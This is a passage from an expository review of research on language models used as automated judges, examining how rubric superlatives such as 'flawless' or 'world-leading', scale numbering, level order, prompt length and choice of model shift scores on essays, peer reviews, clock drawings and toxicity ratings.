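The question "Does this contain any flaw?" also directs the judge's attention to faults, whether or not the judge prefers to answer "yes". In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They took sound chains of reasoning about moral scenarios and damaged some by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. A judge then looked for errors under three prompts.

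| Prompt | Missing steps found | Contradictions found | Inventions found | False alarms on sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is any factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Defines the three kinds of error | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Also directs the judge to check for a missing step | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

With the first prompt, which is close to "Does this contain any flaw?", the judge overlooked most of the missing steps and wrongly flagged a fifth of the sound chains. The definitions in the second prompt helped without adding false alarms. The last prompt, which told the judge to check for one particular fault, caught a few more missing steps but more than doubled the false alarms and made the judge worse at finding other errors. If 10 chains in 100 lacked a step and the other 90 were sound, the judge would catch about one more real fault with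 the last prompt than with the second, and wrongly flag 27 more sound chains. A superlative such as "flawless" probably has a weaker effect than the last prompt because it doesn't specify which flaw to look for.

Automated judges sometimes look for faults without being instructed to. Rao and Callison-Burch describe two answers that most human raters had called "entirely accurate". All five judges rated both only "partially accurate", and one judge faulted the claim that an SD card "doesn't require a power supply". A literal reading of "entirely" can explain a drop to "mostly accurate", which allows minor inaccuracies, but not the further drop to "partially accurate". The judges evidently treated the errors as serious.

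In a small experiment on essays, a rubric phrased around faults lowered scores. Pol and Xie (2025), in *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o score ten expert-graded essays from the Advanced Placement US history exam for high school students. They used the official rubric, a rewrite that emphasised merits and another that emphasised deficits. On a scale from 0 to 6, scores averaged 0.2 points above the human scores with the merit rewrite and 1.2 points below them with the deficit rewrite. Scores given with the official rubric matched the human scores exactly about 74% of the time, more often than with either rewrite.

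Pol and Xie intended the three versions to mean the same. They checked this with SBERT, a program that converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, and required a similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1. Such a score mainly shows that two texts cover the same subject in similar words. Rubrics for the same exam share nearly all their vocabulary, so a small edit that changes the standard may barely lower the similarity. For example, "explains the historical context" could become "fails to explain the historical context fully". An essay with a partial explanation might earn the point under the first wording and correctly lose it under the second.

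Ten essays are too few to establish the size of either shift. If the effect varied from essay to essay with a standard deviation of one point, the average over ten essays would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. A drop of 1.2 points would exceed that margin, but a rise of 0.2 would not. Both figures also compare the judges with human scorers rather than with the same judges under the official rubric, so they include any harshness or generosity the judges already had. Pol and Xie add that, under the deficit version, Gemini lowered the scores of middling essays 299% more often than GPT-4o, or about four times as often. With so few essays, that difference may reflect only a handful of scores.

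### When reversing the criterion changes nothing

A judge can also be too insensitive to wording. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions with criteria written by clinicians, and had another model reverse one criterion for each. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, assessed the same response against the original criterion and the reversed one. Its verdict should have changed every time, but it changed for 16.8% of responses written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those by a LLaMA model.

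In nearly all the failures, the judge found both the criterion and its reversal violated. This happened for 82.4% of the Gemma responses and 64.7% of the LLaMA ones, while the judge found both satisfied for only 0.8% and 3.1%. By the formula above, it leaned towards "no" by 31 to 41 points. Yet in Hwang and colleagues' experiment, the same model contradicted itself on only 17% of items and leaned by less than 3 points.

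The reversed criteria may explain part of the difference. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, and although the researchers inspected the pairs by hand, medical criteria are hard to reverse exactly. For example, the opposite of "names the right drug and the right dose" is "gets at least one of them wrong". If the reversal is written as "names the wrong drug and the wrong dose", a response with the right drug and the wrong dose meets neither version, and the judge is right to reject it both times. The same mistake is easy to make with "flawless", whose opposite is "has at least one flaw". If the reversal is written as "is full of flaws", most essays will meet neither version.

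The judge may also have been assessing whether the response was good instead of whether it met the criterion, in which case reversing the criterion would make no difference. Benchmark designers anticipate this mistake. The HealthBench grading prompt, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reproduces, tells the judge to report whether an undesirable criterion is met, "and not whether the response is good or not". *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, devotes several paragraphs to the same point. The confusion can reverse the effect of a penalty. If "contains any flaw" carries negative points and the judge returns "true" to mean that an essay is good, a faultless essay loses points.

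Language models often miss reversed instructions in tasks other than judging, too. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models that had answered a prompt correctly gave a different answer to its negated version in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases.

This failure is the opposite of oversensitivity to wording, because the verdict stays the same when the meaning reverses. A judge that mostly ignores the criterion would give steady verdicts when "has no errors" becomes "is flawless", but it would also miss a real change in the standard. Bagaria and colleagues' judge did not reliably follow changes in the work itself. When they kept the criterion fixed and replaced a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%.

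Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. On HealthBench, the classifiers' average accuracy across the two verdicts was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Criteria that the judge found violated were longer on average and more often contained words such as "not" and "fail". They argue that a verdict should not be predictable from the rubric alone, but some criteria are harder to meet than others. A classifier could learn that "flawless" predicts failure because few responses are flawless, even if the judge applied the word correctly.

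## How wording compares with scale numbers, order and choice of model

Suppose a judge gives a 5 to only 3% of essays under a rubric that reserves the score for "flawless" work. The word may be the reason, but the same judge might give just as few 5s if the rubric used "accurate" instead. Some judges avoid the highest and lowest scores however the levels are worded. Scores also depend on the order of the levels, the numbers beside them and the choice of model.

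### Clock drawings scored from 0 to 5

Top scores can be scarce even when a rubric contains no superlative. One example comes from the Clock Drawing Test, which screens for cognitive impairment. A patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 to 5. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave 597 of these drawings to four language models that can read images. Clinicians had scored 97 of the drawings 0, and there were 100 for each score from 1 to 5. The prompt described a 5 as an "accurate depiction of the clock task" and a 4 as "reasonably accurate".

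Of the 100 drawings with a human score of 5, GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 and a 4 to 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to three of them. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0. Yet 92% of GPT-5's scores were within a point of the human score, about the same as for the best image classifier trained on such drawings (91%). In a validation study, counting scores within a point as agreement would hide the loss of most of the top scores.

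Any imperfect judge compresses scores somewhat, because errors at the ends of a scale can only go inwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with the trained classifier. GPT-5 scored 34.0% of the drawings too close to the middle, and the classifier 25.6%. But the classifier had learned from tens of thousands of scored drawings how the human scorers separated a 4 from a 5, while GPT-5 had only the words "reasonably accurate" and "accurate" to go by.

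When Zhang and colleagues added 30 scored examples to GPT-5's prompt, five for each level, the share of correct 5s rose from 22% to 52%, though correct 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. They also tried removing the clinical language, in case medical terms were making the model cautious. This version of the prompt addressed an image-quality expert instead of a neuropsychologist and left out clinical criteria, but kept the same six level descriptions. The share of correct 5s fell to 5%. If the researchers had also changed "accurate" to "flawless", they might have wrongly attributed the drop to that word.

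The same pattern appeared in 386 drawings from Thailand, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that compression is intrinsic to these models rather than caused by the prompt. The large gain from examples counts against this at the top of the scale. They also argue that GPT-5 can give top scores but avoids doing so, since it gave a 5 to 26 drawings with a human score of 4. But it gave a 5 to only 22 drawings with a human score of 5, so it barely distinguished the two levels. A model that could tell them apart but avoided the top score would still give it more often to the better drawings. The argument is stronger at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings with a human score of 0 and to only 2% of those with a 1.

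Judges also compress their scores on essays that humans have scored, but not every judge avoids the top of the scale. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses it scored, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small tended to give a 4. Such differences are another reason to compare two wordings with the same judge.

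### The order of the levels and the labels beside them

Li and colleagues tested whether a rubric's layout affects scores when the level descriptions stay the same. Their standard prompt listed the levels from 1 to 5. They reversed the list, shuffled it, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table gives the range of flip rates across four collections of chatbot responses.

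| Judge | Scores changed by reversing or shuffling the levels | Scores changed by letters or Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19–28% | 16–23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22–39% | 18–26% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 23–33% | 17–27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26–34% | 24–52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32–46% | 28–40% |

These rates include noise between repeated runs, which the study did not subtract, although it set the temperature to zero. Most changes were small. On the largest collection, reversing the list changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores, by an average of 1.2 points. The overall distribution of scores hardly changed for any judge except Qwen3-8B, the smallest, so increases and decreases must have largely cancelled out. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on that collection stayed between .56 and .59 under all five layouts.

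Adding a sample answer scored 5 usually had a larger effect, changing between 35% and 49% of scores, and generally improved agreement with human scores. When the sample answer had a lower score, several judges gave that score to other responses more often. This result and the scored clock drawings both suggest that an example can define a score level more firmly than its written description does.

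*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as a multiple-choice question, in which a judge may favour an option because of its position in the list. Six open-weight judges scored each text ten times, with the levels in a different order each time. Every score appeared twice in every position, so a judge unaffected by order would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference for any position.

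In a rubric that runs from 1 to 5, the top score comes last. If these position preferences hold in that usual order, Gemma-3-27B will give too many 5s and GPT-OSS-20B too few, whether the label is "flawless" or "excellent". Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale weakened the preference by about a third, and writing the levels as prose instead of a list strengthened it by about a fifth.

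The order of the criteria also affects scores when a judge rates several at once. In the most extreme case, one criterion's average score varied by 0.80 points on a five-point scale depending on its position.

Xu and colleagues also compared the average over ten orders with the average over ten repeats of the usual order. The top-scoring response of four candidates differed between the two on 15% to 41% of prompts. A preference for certain positions can't fully explain this, because the winner changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, which is nearly neutral. Ties may explain some of the rest. At temperature zero, repeats of one order give nearly the same whole number each time, so two responses can easily tie for the top score. Averages over different orders are often fractions, which break such ties.

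### The numbers on the scale

The numbers on a scale can change how a judge interprets its levels. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales varied in their number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they allowed decimals, and whether they included negative numbers. The researchers converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1. Changing only one feature of the scale moved scores by about 0.10 on average and moved about 20% of texts between low, middle and high categories.

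Rounding produces part of this effect. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them to 0, 0.5 or 1 moves them by 0.125 on average, close to the 0.146 that Jo and colleagues found when they switched a three-point scale between decimals and whole numbers. On a 21-point scale, rounding should move scores by only about 0.01, but they moved by 0.078. The remainder may include variation between repeated runs, which the study did not subtract.

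Toxicity scores were much higher on scales with negative numbers. With decimals allowed, 47% to 52% of texts fell into the high category on scales centred on 0, compared with 12% to 22% on scales without negative numbers. The models apparently treated 0 as "not toxic", although the prompt gave that meaning to the lowest number. A mildly toxic comment might receive a 2 on a scale from −5 to 5, which converts to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and counts as highly toxic. The German survey respondents who rated their success in life made a similar shift. Giving the models a detailed rubric didn't make their scores steadier.

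Scales of different lengths also differ in wording. On the whole-number sentiment scales, the top label was "positive" with three points, "very positive" with five and "extremely positive" with 11 or 21. If the longer scales produced fewer top scores, either the numbers or the stronger adverb could be responsible. The comparison between scales with and without negative numbers avoids this problem.

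Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied only the range of the scale, allowing fractions throughout. Six judges and 12 people scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The judges agreed best with the people on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. Individual judges were less consistent across scales on open-ended tasks, such as rating chatbot answers, than on tasks with clearer criteria.

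### Ten models and three lengths of prompt

Many features of an automated judge affect its scores, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that the effects are usually modest. They combined ten recent models, three prompts of increasing length and four scales into 120 judge designs. Each judge rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Ten people had already rated each of the sentiment sentences, and 15 had rated each of the toxicity sentences, on a scale from 1 to 7.

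On average, a design's mean rating differed from the human mean by 0.11 points, and only 7% of designs were off by more than 0.3. In these means, sentences rated too high offset sentences rated too low. The average error for a single sentence was 0.49 points, still less than a tenth of the scale's range.

The judges were further from the human ratings on toxicity (0.16 points) than on sentiment (0.07), and negative numbers again accounted for much of the deviation. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average deviation for toxicity was 0.31 points, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 on the other scales. In the worst case, changing the scale alone moved a judge's mean rating by 0.93 points. The human raters also agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment, so design may matter more where the standard is less clear, as it probably is for "exceptionally novel".

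In a second task, the judges decided whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were correct. This time the 60 designs combined the ten models and three prompts with two levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and never fell below 92.7%. But the judges could see the correct answer, unlike an essay marker, and most of the labels used to measure their accuracy came from the judges themselves. Where at least 90% of the designs agreed, their verdict counted as correct, which settled 553 of the 600 items. On the 47 items that the researchers labelled by hand, accuracy was only 64.4%.

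The prompts changed the kind of errors judges made more than the number. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it wrongly accepts an answer, so leniency doesn't measure how often the judge errs. It fell from 81.3% under the shortest prompt to 52.4% under the longest. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and cover 12,000 verdicts for each prompt.

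| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instruction | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short, with four examples | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long, with rules and 14 examples | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

Although leniency fell by 29 points, the judges became only slightly stricter, accepting 1.9 percentage points fewer answers under the longest prompt. Errors were rare, so 81 fewer wrong acceptances and 150 more wrong rejections greatly changed the ratio between the two.

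The longest prompt also set a stricter standard. Under one of its rules, "one critical error" makes a whole response false, even if the final answer looks plausible. This comes close to requiring a flawless response. A judge that rejected a correct answer because of faulty reasoning would be following the rule, but the rejection would still count as an error in the study if nearly all the other designs had accepted the answer. Part of the fall in leniency may therefore be a legitimate threshold shift. The rule's own effect is unknown because step-by-step instructions and ten more examples were added at the same time.

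The effect of the prompt varied widely between models. Between the shortest and the longest prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro's leniency fell from 82.6% to 28.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose slightly, from 73.9% to 75.0%. Across all prompts, leniency ranged from 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured the answers because another Gemini model wrote them. Two designs that differed only in model disagreed on 4.1% of items, compared with 2.5% for designs that differed only in prompt and 2.0% for designs that differed only in reasoning effort.

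Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model matters most in both tasks. Their toxicity ratings support this only if the scale from −3 to 3 is excluded. When it is included, changing the scale moved the mean rating by 0.19 points on average, compared with 0.15 for changing the model. Excluding it reduces the effect of changing the scale to 0.07 and leaves the effect of changing the model at 0.15.

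Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, reached a similar conclusion from more than a million scores given by four judges under nine prompting strategies. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the choice of strategy explained 1.2%. Another 5.6% arose because the same strategy affected judges differently. For example, translating the instructions and rubric into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32.

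Gemma 3's rise partly reflects an unusually low starting point. Under the basic English prompt, it gave human-written reference answers an average of 2.29 out of 5, while its scores under the other strategies were similar to the other judges'. Someone who had tried only the basic prompt could easily have blamed the rubric for the low scores.

### Controls for a test of superlatives

A test of wording has to keep the numbers on the scale fixed. If a researcher adds "flawless" as a sixth point above "excellent" on a five-point scale, a fall in top scores could come from the word, the extra level or the new number. Replacing "excellent" with "flawless" as the label for 5 changes only the word.

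Both wordings should be tested in the same set of shuffled level orders, because a single order could hide the effect of the word even if both wordings share it. A judge that favours the last place may keep giving 5s there under any label. A few orders are enough. For the judges that benefited from shuffling, Xu and colleagues found that three orders produced about two thirds of the improvement in agreement with human scores that ten orders did, and five produced about 85%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones.

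The test also needs several models, with a separate result for each. If "flawless" lowered one judge's top-score rate by ten percentage points and raised another's by ten, their average would show no effect. Combining models is still useful for producing scores. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, groups of three designs with different models had 35% to 37% less bias than single designs. Some of the judges must also give enough top scores for a fall to be visible, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not do on the clock drawings.

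## Existing rubrics whose top level is a superlative

Several existing rubrics reserve their top level for work that is flawless, world-leading or entirely accurate. Scores under these rubrics show how rarely judges give that level. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the superlative, because none of the studies below changed only that word.

### "Technically flawless" papers at NeurIPS

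NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks reviewers for an overall score from 1 to 10 in its *2024 Reviewer Guidelines* (2024). A 10, labelled "Award quality", is for a "technically flawless paper with groundbreaking impact" on at least one area of AI. A 9 also requires a technically flawless paper, while an 8 requires a "technically strong" one and a 7 a "technically solid" one. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has used the same phrase for its top level.

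"Technically flawless" therefore separates a 9 from an 8 but not a 10 from a 9. Read literally, the description of a 9 is more demanding than that of a 10. It requires "flawless evaluation, resources, and reproducibility", where a 10 requires only exceptionally strong ones, and it requires excellent impact on several areas as well as groundbreaking impact on one. A judge that applied the descriptions literally would never give a 9, because any paper good enough for a 9 would also qualify for a 10. Human reviewers do give 9s, so they presumably rely on the labels "Award quality" and "Very Strong Accept".

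NeurIPS reviewers rarely give a 9 or a 10. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) reports that of 16,635 reviews from 2024, 14 gave a 10 and 80 gave a 9. Those scores make up 0.6% of the reviews, compared with 5.6% for an 8. NeurIPS publishes reviews only for accepted papers and for rejected papers whose authors agree, so if the counts come from published reviews, the share of 9s and 10s across all submissions was probably even lower. The word "flawless" may be one reason these scores are rare, but the requirement of "groundbreaking" impact is at least as demanding, and most papers without a single error would still not meet it.

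The form in NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) has only six levels. The top level keeps the old 10's description under the milder label "Strong Accept". The next level has the old 7's description, so "technically strong" is gone and a reviewer must choose between "flawless" and "solid". Comparing human scores from the two years would not reveal the effect of "flawless", because the word is in the top level of both forms, while the label and the number of levels changed.

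### Language models with the NeurIPS guidelines

Early machine reviewers were known for giving high scores. In *AI-Driven Review Systems*, Tyser, Segev and colleagues (2024) listed inflated scores among the risks of automated reviewing. To counter the inflation, they gave their models the review form, the reviewer guide, the previous year's statistics and other documents.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Most of the models scored papers above the human average. On a scale from 1 to 10, Llama-3.3-70B was 2.43 points too generous on the NeurIPS papers, while GPT-5.4, a newer model, was about half a point too harsh on the ICLR papers. The prompt gave only the short labels from the NeurIPS scale, such as "Award quality", and left out the full descriptions, which include the word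 "flawless". The study shows that many models are generous without those descriptions, but it does not show whether the descriptions would have made them stricter.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had three open-weight models score 1,500 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 on a scale of 1 to 10. The models received either the paper alone, the paper with a conference's complete official guidelines, or the paper with a version of the guidelines that ChatGPT had rewritten as instructions. The researchers compared each score with the average from the paper's human reviewers, using root mean squared error, which penalises large misses more than small ones.

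| Model | Error without guidelines | Error with official NeurIPS text | Error with rewritten NeurIPS text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.06 | 2.07 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3.86 | 2.72 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.58 | 2.51 | 3.32 |

The official NeurIPS text reduced every model's error by about a point, and the rewrite lost much or all of that gain. The rewrite probably removed something useful, because when ChatGPT rewrote the guidelines of ICLR and of ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for language research, no model's error changed by more than about 0.2 points. This may have been the descriptions of the overall scores. The rewritten version keeps four subscores that run from "poor" to "excellent", but it doesn't describe any overall score.

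Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada say they used the official text without modification, so the prompt probably included the lines about technically flawless papers. But they don't print it, and the models may not have relied on those lines. Every prompt with guidelines ended with a separate short scale on which an 8 means "Accept" and a 10 "Strong Accept". On the 2024 NeurIPS form, an 8 is already a strong accept, so the models had two definitions of an 8.

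The models may also have read guidelines from a different year than the paper cites. It cites the 2024 guidelines, but the rewritten version has the four subscores of the 2025 form. If the official text was also from 2025, the models read a scale that stops at 6, followed by an instruction to score up to 10. A model that used the six-level scale would have given many papers a 4 or a 5. Human reviewers typically give similar scores on the longer scale, so the model's error would have fallen for a reason unrelated to superlatives.

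Checking a paper against a checklist could also lower its score, whatever the rubric's top level requires. A sample review by Qwen3-30B-A3B criticizes a paper on numbered checklist questions about code, error bars and societal impact. The NeurIPS guidelines mention a checklist but don't print its questions, so the ones in the review came either from the model's training or from additional text it was given.

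### A wider spread and a lower average

Without guidelines, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave a large share of the papers the same score. With the NeurIPS guidelines, its scores spread over much more of the scale and came closer to the human scores. This counts against a simple claim that superlatives suppress scores. If "flawless" had only discouraged the model from using the top of the scale, the scores should have clustered below it.

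The average score probably did fall, though. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada suggest that the model without guidelines defaulted to the average score in the dataset, but the size of its error rules out the human average. The error has two parts:

$$\text{error}^2 = (\text{average gap})^2 + (\text{standard deviation of the gaps})^2,$$

where a gap is the model's score minus the human score. For a judge that gives every paper the same score, the gaps vary exactly as much as the human scores do. Individual scores at ICLR 2021 had a standard deviation of about 1.4, calculated from the counts in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, and averages over several reviewers vary less. A judge that always gave the human average would therefore have an error of about 1.4 or less. An error of 3.06 implies an average gap of about 2.7 points. Since the human average at ICLR 2021 was 5.4, the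 model was probably giving most papers about an 8.

The average gap can't be larger than the error, so it was at most 2.07 with the NeurIPS text. If the model had been too generous, as most models were, its average score fell by at least half a point. Even with the NeurIPS text, it was less accurate than a judge that gives every paper the average human score.

The literal meaning of "flawless" can't explain most of that fall. On the 2024 form, the word separates a 9 from an 8, so applying it strictly would only turn 9s and 10s into 8s. Lowering an 8 to a 6 depends on what the form requires for a 7 or an 8, such as "excellent impact on at least one area of AI". "Flawless" could still have made the model stricter across the whole scale, but the experiment can't separate that effect from that of the other descriptions.

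The same study includes a superlative in a yes/no question. Gemini 2.5 Pro derived 20 favourable and unfavourable questions from 30 thorough human reviews, and one of the favourable ones is whether the paper is "exceptionally well-written and easy to follow". The judge either read the questions and chose a score freely, or had to add a point for each favourable "yes", subtract one for each unfavourable "yes" and convert the total to a scale from 1 to 10. The calculation raised the error by 1.1 to 1.2 points for all three models. With 20 questions on a nine-point range, a single answer moves the result by only 0.45 points before rounding, so the superlative can account for little of this increase.

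### "World-leading" research

The Research Excellence Framework, the United Kingdom's national research assessment, scores journal articles from 1* to 4* for originality, significance and rigour. A 4* article is "world-leading", a 3* "internationally excellent", a 2* "internationally recognised" and a 1* "nationally recognised". Judging whether an article is world-leading requires knowledge of the rest of its field.

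In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores*, Thelwall (2025) had Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B score 2,780 articles in health and the life sciences. The model received the official instructions for expert reviewers, but only each article's title and abstract. It scored every article ten times under each of 58 prompts. In one typical run, it gave a 4* to 35 articles, a 3* to 2,643 and a 2* to 102.

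Gemma rated only 1.3% of the articles in that run "world-leading", but the superlative wording can't be the whole reason why it kept to 3*. In about 1.6 million requests, it also never gave a 1*, which has the modest description "nationally recognised", although the human scorer gave a 1* to about 1% of the articles. Thelwall suggests that the cause could be the official instructions or a general tendency towards cautious optimism.

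The abstracts may also be partly responsible. An abstract gives little information about how rigorous a study was, so even a careful human might hesitate to call the work world-leading. Thelwall did not give Gemma the full articles in this experiment.

Gemma distinguished between the articles it had called "internationally excellent" when a prompt allowed values between the whole stars. One run produced 17 different scores, with 1,362 articles below 3* and 600 above, but the highest was 3.75*, short of the 4* for "world-leading". In a run that allowed half stars, 12 articles got 3.5* and none got 4*. A judge that can give fractions can therefore rank an article above others without giving it the top rating. The finer scores were less repeatable. Running an identical prompt again changed 29% of them, compared with 3% to 5% under similar prompts that produced only whole stars.

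Asking Gemma for the lowest score an article might get lowered its scores, but it also reduced their average correlation with the human scores from .35 to .28. This was a direct request for harshness, unlike a superlative in the top level, but the result shows that a judge can become stricter while ranking work less well.

Thelwall also varied the request without changing the standard. Some prompts replaced "score" with "rate", "grade" or "assess", and others told the model that its judgement was based on the title and abstract. Mentioning the abstract lowered Gemma's correlation with the human scores to about .2, but these prompts worked best for ChatGPT 4.1-mini. Across all 58 prompts, those that worked well for one model tended to work badly for the other ($r = -.68$).

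Averaging helped here, as it did in the experiments with paraphrased judging prompts. For Gemma, averaging ten scores from differently worded prompts usually gave a higher correlation than averaging ten from the same prompt, for example .37 instead of .35. For each of five other models, the average over all 58 prompts had a higher correlation than the best single prompt. Llama 4 Scout's correlations ranged from .03 to .40 with single prompts and reached .45 with the average. Those five models ran each prompt only once, so part of their gain may come from having 58 scores instead of one.

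None of the 58 prompts changed the phrase "world-leading". Thelwall kept the official instructions fixed, arguing that changing them would change the task. Because the aim was to rank articles, the evaluation relied on correlations, which a uniform shift in strictness would not have affected. The human scores came from one person, who used the official system but was not an official assessor.

### "Entirely accurate" answers

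Judges' scores can also differ from people's when people apply an absolute description loosely. Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges on LFQA, a collection of long answers to questions from an online forum. LFQA's top level for factual accuracy is "entirely accurate", and the description adds that such an answer "can be relied upon as a trusted source of information". Jev, the model that chooses among fixed answers, gave this level about a quarter as often as the human annotators did.

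Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain the difference. On the 23 answers where all three raters chose the same level, Jev matched them 17% of the time. On the 95 answers where they disagreed, it matched their rounded average rating 46% of the time. If noisy labels were the explanation, Jev should have done better where the raters were unanimous.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters tended to give the top level to answers with errors, such as one claiming that an SD card needs no power supply. The judges disagreed with the human label on that answer, but were right to withhold the top level. Low agreement with people is therefore poor evidence that an absolute word has misled a judge.

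The labels may also reflect something other than accuracy. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote an answer predicted 57% of the accuracy labels. Across all of LFQA's criteria, no judge matched the labels significantly more often than this kind of rule did.

How software converts a judge's answer into a score can also change how often answers get the top score. Perplexity's Decider assigns a probability to each level. With the same level descriptions, 70 of 117 answers were rated "entirely accurate" when Rao and Callison-Burch took the most probable level, but only 43 of 120 were when they averaged the levels, weighted by probability, and rounded the result. Suppose the Decider gives "entirely accurate" a probability of 45%, "mostly accurate" 35% and "partially accurate" 20%. The most probable level is the top one, but on a scale from 1 to 4 the average is 3.25, which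 rounds to "mostly accurate".

Judges can avoid a high level even when its description contains no absolute word. Jev and three ordinary language models rated the complexity of chatbot responses from HelpSteer2. They never gave a 4 or a 5, although the description of level 4 is not absolute and the human labels placed 10 of the 90 responses there.

### Low scores for learner essays

The gap was largest on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. There, 36% of the human labels were 4 or 5, while Jev and the three language models gave those scores at most 4% of the time. Rounding exaggerates the difference, because each human label is the average of two ratings, with halves rounded up. Of the individual ratings, 25% were 4 or 5.

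The top level for grammar is demanding but not absolute, since it allows "few or no errors", though the criterion also describes a 5 as "native-like facility". The judges were also harsh below that level. For essays with a label of 3, 4 or 5, Jev most often gave a 2. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 192 of 258 essays a 1 for grammar, a score that the human raters used once in 516 ratings. Adding a point to every score would have raised the judges' exact agreement with the labels from 13–30% to 47–60%. The two human raters matched each other 51% of the time.

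A stricter threshold for a 5 can't alone turn a 3 into a 2. "Native-like" may still have contributed to the lower scores, because moving one end of a scale outwards can stretch the whole scale, as Parducci's theory predicts for human raters. A judge that treats fluent native writing as the standard for a 5 may place most learners near the bottom.

Rao and Callison-Burch's main explanation is that the human raters followed conventions that the rubric doesn't state. The grammar levels differ only in how many errors they mention: errors "throughout", "many", "some", "minimal", or "few or no". Raters who trained on learner essays know roughly how many errors count as "some" for a learner. An automated judge is given only the word "some" and may apply the standards of native writing.

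The results for individual criteria fit this explanation. On cohesion, where the descriptions name visible features such as transitional words, the judges matched the labels 36% to 45% of the time, close to the 45% for a human rater. On grammar, they matched 0.4% to 19% of the time, compared with 50% for a human rater. If the explanation is right, a rubric without any superlative can still produce low scores because the judge interprets its words differently from the people who gave the reference scores.

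The Decider is an exception. It read the same descriptions without sample essays, yet one version matched the ELLIPSE labels 51.0% of the time, almost exactly the human rate. So the missing conventions don't make every judge harsh, and nothing disclosed about the Decider's training explains its success. Rao and Callison-Burch call their account exploratory. They inferred the conventions from the judges' errors and never rewrote a description to see whether the scores changed. They also consider literal reading, shared training and a general reluctance to give top levels, and say that their data can't distinguish between these causes.

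### "Exceptional originality"

Deciding whether a paper is "exceptionally novel" requires knowledge of earlier work, which an automated judge may not have.

AgentReview, a system that simulates peer review with language models, has a similarly worded instruction that forbids a score of 7 or higher before the authors have replied, unless the paper shows "exceptional originality" and significantly advances the state of the art. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which presents a benchmark for machine-assisted peer review, reports that AgentReview's scores vary little and that high scores are lacking, and gives this instruction as a likely reason.

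That explanation is plausible because explicit rules about withholding credit also had drastic effects when language models graded exams. But it is inferred from the scores and the prompt, not tested by running AgentReview with and without the instruction. The instruction also combines two requirements, so originality may not be the one that matters.

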